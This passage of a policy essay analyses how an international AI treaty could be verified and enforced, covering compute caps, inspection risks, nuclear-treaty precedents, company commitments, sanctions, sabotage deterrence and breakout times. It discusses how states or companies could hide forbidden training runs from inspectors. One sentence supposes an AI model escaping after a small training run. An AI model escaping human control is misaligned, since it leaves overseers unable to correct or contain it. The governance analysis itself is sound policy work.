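Even if every check worked, more efficient algorithms would weaken any limit on compute, including the one in MIRI's draft. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about a sixth of its level each year to keep capability from rising. The table shows what a cheating party would need to reach the cap in 90 days, using H100s that each draw about a kilowatt.

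| Years after signing | Cap in operations | Chips needed | Power in megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 0.15 |

After about eight months, the forbidden run would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. After two years, it would need fewer than the "thousands" of chips for which Baker and colleagues designed their methods. Better chips would shrink the run further. A cheat that could wait a year for its model, instead of 90 days, would need only about 8,000 chips at the start and could stay below 10 megawatts from the first day.

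The parties could leave the cap at 10^26 operations to keep it easy to check, but then it would restrain them less each year. It might also be too high from the start, since Jared Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below it. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Inspectors who only added up the operations in each training run would have missed the acceleration.

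A much lower cap would affect current models but would be harder to enforce. MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) forbids runs above 10^24 operations. About 320 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days, so the treaty can't depend on satellites to find violations and has to require tracking of nearly every chip.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say they would prefer governments to approve a safety case for each system, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a convincing one would contain. Scher and Thiergart use training compute as a substitute because inspectors can count it.

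The cap on research compute that the AI Futures Project prefers would also cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines compute caps, since researchers need computing to find out which ideas work. If so, the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from years without such a limit would be too high. However, inspectors would need to tell research from ordinary use of a finished model, and Kimpson's sensor can do that only when the research involves training.

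Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on compute can prevent a particular capability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others can build similar models. A compute treaty may therefore be worth having even if it works for only a few years, as long as the parties use that time to prepare.

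### Checks that expose too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because of a trade-off. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to know that the rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that would help the state win a war. If the lightest checks that would expose cheating already reveal enough to invite an attack, no level of checking is acceptable to both sides. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI.

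Iraq shows that the fear can be justified. While United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons in the 1990s, American intelligence used their access to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed buildings belonging to those services.

The same data centre can serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and an army. Daley warns that inspectors who count its chips and measure its traffic could learn how quickly the country can switch its computing to military use and where the bottlenecks are. An attacker could also use a complete chip registry to choose targets.

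Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But each also had submarines at sea that could retaliate if the other destroyed those bases. A country whose most capable AI runs in a dozen registered buildings may have no comparable reserve. Harack and colleagues suggest research on containerised data centres, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places after inspection. They also advise states to keep ordinary AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors have less reason to go near it.

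The parties can also reduce what each check reveals. If 1,000 sites each report only "compliant" or "not compliant" once a day, a year of reports contains 365,000 yes-or-no answers, or about 46 kilobytes, which is far too little to contain a model's weights. If the sites instead reported every second how busy their chips were, a rival could work out when each training run began and how often it failed.

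Daley would let the inspected party confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. He worries more that better technology may make agreement harder. AI tools can draw more conclusions from harmless-looking data, so the inspected state releases less of it. The other side then has more doubts and demands more access. This cycle is plausible, but it depends on inspectors receiving data that they can analyse later. A neutral data centre that released only a result and then erased its memory would give them much less to analyse.

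### Should an agreement ban only what can be seen?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. An underground test could look like an earthquake on the instruments of the time, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They asked for seven inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Khrushchev feared the inspectors would spy, and some Americans worried that the Soviet Union would muffle its explosions in large underground caves.

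Daley points out that neither number came from a scientific calculation. If each inspection had a one-in-five chance of exposing a secret programme, three inspections a year would have a 49% chance of catching it, and seven would have a 79% chance. Scientists can calculate these probabilities, but a government has to decide how much risk to accept.

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. The signatories moved their testing underground and continued to develop new weapons. About three-quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground, most of them after the treaty.

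An AI treaty built in the same way would ban large unregistered data centres and very large training runs, but not small experiments or research on algorithms. Developers would probably respond as the nuclear powers did, by moving their efforts to whatever remained legal. They are already getting more out of reinforcement learning and more efficient methods.

For nuclear tests, this shift was partly a success. Explosions in the air spread radioactive fallout over people who had nothing to do with the arms race, and underground explosions mostly did not. The tests that were easiest to see also did the most direct harm. The same is not true of AI, because a model that escapes after a small, efficient training run is no safer than an equally capable one from a huge run, and it is harder to find.

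Banning only what the parties can detect is therefore a reasonable start, but it isn't enough. They could add duties to report other activities, backed by whistleblowers and interviews. A state may break a duty that is hard to check, but at least its staff will know that it is doing so. Some promises will remain almost impossible to check. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules about AI in weapons, even after years of work. Presidents Trump and Xi's understanding about human involvement in major military operations is one example of a promise that is hard to check. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

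Daley's own example is less strict than a ban. The United States and China would each announce every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but they could make the runs as large as they liked. Each would gain some protection from surprise. But a country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to warn its rival.

As detection improves, a treaty can cover more activities. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about whether their instruments could measure that accurately. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect two years later. Scientists from many countries meanwhile spent two decades developing the methods that the later comprehensive test ban relies on. AI is moving too fast to wait that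 long, but the work can begin without a treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by Chinese, American and other researchers, calls for more joint testing of ways to check AI commitments. The American and Chinese governments could start with a single rack of chips that contains no secrets, and let each side's engineers try to hide a training run from the other's.

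## What happens when a party cheats or leaves?

Suppose the evaluators at Birch report a forbidden training run. Birch says its engineers thought the limit applied only to new models, and that they were improving an old one. Ash and Cedar have to decide whether to believe this, and whether to help Birch comply or penalize it.

### Help or punishment?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) favour helping states comply. They assume states tend to keep their treaties, though they admit nobody can prove this statistically. Busy officials follow an existing rule unless they have a strong reason to reconsider it. Governments also shape treaties to suit their interests before they sign, and most feel some obligation to keep their word.

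Chayes and Chayes think that states which break a treaty are rarely cheating deliberately. The wording may be ambiguous. For example, a 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build certain large radars only on the periphery of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The next one, at Krasnoyarsk, was about 700 kilometres from the border. A state may also lack the capacity to comply. A government that promises to cut sulphur emissions by 30% has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes inspectors and money. Sanctions solve neither problem, and they are expensive and hard to organise.

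Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They compare governments to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. A good record of complying with easy treaties is weak evidence about whether states would comply with a demanding one.

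In one example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. A deeper cut makes cheating more tempting, so it requires a longer punishment, and even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs assumed, but an AI agreement can also be too ambitious for any punishment available to its members to sustain.

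Both accounts fit parts of an AI agreement. A company that reports an incident two days late may have misread the word "serious", and it gains little from the delay, so the other parties should help it do better. A pause in training requires a much greater sacrifice, because the parties give up the thing they compete on and a cheater may gain a lasting lead. The account by Downs and colleagues fits this case better. Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance. That standard works for pollution, where one dirty factory does limited harm, but one secret training run could produce the model that a pause is meant to prevent.

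Clear wording still matters even when violations are punished. If the rule on old models is vague, Ash and Cedar can't tell a mistake from deliberate cheating and will hesitate to act. The protocol could give Birch seven days to stop the run and open its records, with an automatic penalty if it doesn't.

States have combined help with pressure before. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1987 Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending production of ozone-destroying chemicals. The other parties restricted its exports of these chemicals, foreign donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. But Russia had little to gain by cheating, so it was an easier case than a company close to a breakthrough would be.

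### How well have AI companies kept their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence from the companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

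Some of those 11 companies may guard their weights well without saying so publicly, since most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. The scores reflect what outsiders could confirm, and they can't show whether the companies would have done the same things without promising.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were more specific, because they required each company to publish a safety framework. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that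 matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject explains only part of the shortfall.

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' announcements did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes, and they left out weakenings more often than improvements (70% against 52%). A language model did the first round of coding and no second person checked Zhu's judgements, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A company may have a good reason to drop a commitment, but readers can't judge that reason if they don't know about the change.

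The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for a ban on the most advanced AI, so its standards are demanding, but the companies' own documents confirm some of these changes.

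This record looks much as Downs and colleagues would predict. Companies give up little by publishing a framework, and 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories did so. A company that pauses alone could lose its lead, and the leading companies loosened their promise to pause as their models approached the point where it might apply.

### Do evaluators need penalties behind them?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it, and that banks take them seriously because of the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and evaluators who earn a fifth of what its staff earn will eventually apply to work there. The money to match those salaries would probably come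 from people who have invested in Anthropic.

Karpf expects the result to resemble Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. But American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. It also let Enron choose and pay the auditor, and Andersen earned slightly more from its other work for Enron than from the audit. Requiring outside evaluation by law therefore does little if the company still controls the evaluator's income.

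Voluntary supervision can also become stronger. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks, and that laws later made it binding. In nineteenth-century New York, the banks' clearing house, where they settled payments with one another, examined its members and could expel them. Expulsion hurt because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. Evaluators inside AI companies lack this leverage because they control nothing the companies need.

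A legal duty to test can be just as weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which a US government body would test each model before release but could not block the release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Karpf is right that oversight needs a penalty, and whoever controls the penalty must be willing to use it.

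### Making a company pay

The simplest private penalty is a deposit. Ash, Birch and Cedar could each place money with a trustee, who would give the offender's deposit to a public safety fund if an arbitrator found a breach. If the money went to the other two companies, they would have a reason to make accusations. To deter a company that weighs expected gains, the deposit must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If cheating is worth $1 billion, the deposit must be at least $2 billion when the chance is 50%, and about $3.3 billion when it is 30%.

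No deposit deters a company that expects to win the whole market, and existing fines are far smaller than the first deposit. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues add that the meaning of "violation" is legally unclear. The state would have to prove at least 2,000 violations to match that deposit.

Cutting off a company's access to computing would hurt it more. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A cloud provider could stop a customer's training run within hours. But Google supplies computing to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it, so it would be a poor judge of when to cut Anthropic off. A company with its own data centres could carry on training, and a ban on selling it new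 chips would work slowly. If its rivals' computing grew fivefold a year, the company would take about five months to fall to half their level.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, is poorly suited to deterring cheating. A secret training run that harms nobody creates no liability, and a company that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance would help a little, since insurers would want to see the company's safety records before setting a price.

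A government licence is stronger because the state can withdraw it before anyone is harmed. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release. The department used export-control powers and was not punishing a broken agreement, but the order shows how fast a government can act. If following a joint protocol were a condition of the licence, the state could penalise violations itself, and the companies would avoid much of the antitrust risk of punishing a rival together. However, a government that wants its companies to win may ignore violations.

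### Making a state pay

The Montreal Protocol used trade to pressure countries that had not joined. From 1990 its members banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members. They later also banned exports of these chemicals to non-members, and imports of non-members' products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member that proved it met the protocol's limits could be exempted, and a fund helped poorer members with their costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals also helped.

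The members decided in 1993 that they could not feasibly restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. Likewise, members of an AI agreement could block chips and online AI services from non-members, but not every product made with a non-member's model.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed a different weakness, that a veto can block enforcement. The UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia could not use its own veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

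The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, but late. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. The penalty was meant to be automatic, but a party had to trigger it, and it took effect only six years after Iran's first breach. Russia and China also refused to recognise the restored sanctions. An AI agreement could copy the reversed vote and shorten the 30-day wait, but it would still depend on the main trading powers to enforce the penalty.

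Cutting off chip supplies is the obvious sanction for AI, because so few companies can make advanced chips. But it deters only a country that is receiving chips and can keep receiving them by complying. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that throttling China's AI development is in tension with making a deal with it, two policies that Amodei combines. If the United States withholds chips regardless of what China does, it has less left to threaten China with. It could instead offer to relax the controls step by step as China kept the agreement, and restore them after a breach, though China would keep the chips already delivered.

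### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a harsher deterrent that needs no treaty or trust. A state that seems about to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the great powers.

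The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft treaty, which sets low limits on training, includes a similar series of escalating responses. Members would respond to a dangerous project with sanctions, then cyberattacks. They would then seize or disable hardware, and in extreme cases destroy it. They could take these steps against non-members as well as members.

One objection is that nobody knows how much AI progress should trigger an attack. A missile launch is a single event that both sides recognise, whereas AI models improve month by month. A government may attack harmless research if it acts at the first sign of danger, but if it waits for proof, its rival may already have won. With a treaty limit, such as a maximum number of computing operations, both sides would at least know what the attacker was objecting to.

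Escalation is a graver problem. A nuclear-armed government whose data centre has just exploded may not believe that the attack will stop there. The data centre may also run hospital systems or military communications. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities. Remote sites would save lives in an attack, but they would not remove the victim's reasons to retaliate.

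Sabotage also fails against projects that nobody can find. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and international inspectors could not confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium afterwards. Model weights are much easier to hide, because a copy fits on a few disks. A developer that loses a data centre can restart from its last saved copy somewhere else. The threat of sabotage also encourages states to hide and scatter their chips, which makes an agreement harder to verify. Sabotage is a poor substitute for a treaty, though the fear of it may push states towards one.

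### How North Korea left

Leaving openly can be as dangerous as cheating. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", after three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, saying that only one day of its original notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

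North Korea could move quickly because it had kept a reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which it could extract plutonium. The rods were under inspection until it expelled the inspectors in December 2002. An AI agreement should therefore require a party that suspends its withdrawal notice to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave, and should specify what happens to a departing party's equipment.

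MIRI's draft would make a departing state spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still allow action against it afterwards if it raced ahead on AI. But a government that leaves in order to race has no reason to cooperate for a year first, so the safeguards have to be in place before it decides to leave.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to reach the capability the agreement forbids. The American government estimated that Iran needed two or three months to produce enough uranium for one bomb before the 2015 nuclear deal, and would need at least a year under it. The extra time was meant to let other countries notice and respond.

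For AI, breakout time depends heavily on where the chips are and who can switch them on. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^26 operations and three members each own 100,000 H100s. The first keeps them all at home. The second keeps 10,000 at home and the rest in other members' countries, which would refuse to release them. The third keeps them all at home, but locked so that they work only with a licence from the other members. Breaking the locks would take 180 days. Each member needs a week to prepare a run, and the other members need 104 days to detect it, agree on a response and make that response effective.

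| | Chips kept | Chips dispersed | Chips locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips usable on the day of exit | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Days to prepare and break any locks | 7 | 7 | 187 |
| Days to train | 29 | 289 | 29 |
| Breakout time in days | 36 | 296 | 216 |
| Days to spare for the others | None | 192 | 112 |
| Breakout time a year later | 12 | 55 | 192 |

The last row assumes that algorithms become six times more efficient in a year. Dispersal then stops working, because even 10,000 chips can finish before the others respond. The locks hold up better, since more efficient training doesn't help anyone break them.

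But a state could practise breaking the locks on a few chips before it left, and cut the 180 days to almost nothing. Long licences also make the locks less effective. If the third member had just received a 30-day licence with no limit on the size of its runs, it could finish the forbidden run in 29 days without breaking a lock. With a seven-day licence, it could complete only a quarter of the run.

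A half-finished model also shortens breakout time. If the first member had paused its run at the halfway point, it would need only about 14 more days of training. To guard against this, the parties could encrypt the saved weights and divide the key among themselves, but this would work only if nobody had kept a secret copy.

States may refuse to give up this much control. Libya let the United States ship away its nuclear equipment in 2004, and rebels with Western air support overthrew its leader in 2011. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons. A state might accept locks on its chips more readily if its rivals' chips were equally locked.

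A long breakout time also achieves nothing if nobody uses it to respond. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test almost four years after expelling the inspectors, but the Security Council imposed its main sanctions only after that test.

### Those who never joined

Besides racing ahead itself, a country outside the agreement can host researchers who want to escape the rules and undercut companies that have to pay for safety, the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out. Monitoring outsiders is also expensive, which discourages small countries from joining early. MIRI's researchers propose that members attract these countries with access to members' computing clusters and help with costs, while denying outsiders chips and banning imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it could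 face arrest.

Outsiders also depend on the leaders for some of their progress. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A company can learn from a rival's stronger model by training its own model on the other's answers, which is called distillation. Suppose an outsider is nine months behind and gets half its progress by copying. If the leaders stop, it moves at half speed and needs 18 months to catch up instead of nine.

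Developers that publish their weights are the hardest outsiders to deal with, because no fine or sanction can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish weights, had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute assessed them in 2026.

The members therefore have most influence before a release. They could offer such a developer free testing and cheap computing if it agrees to hold back a model that fails, or ask its government to step in. They could also follow the precedent of the Montreal Protocol's exemption and let a developer that passes the same tests as the members sell in their markets without signing anything.

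After a release, members could forbid their cloud companies from hosting the model. That would hinder anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies, but not a criminal with a single server. Members would then have to rely on defences such as fixing the software flaws the model can exploit and screening orders for dangerous DNA. If they know that an outsider is about six months from publishing such a model, the best use of a pause may be to fix those flaws before it is released.
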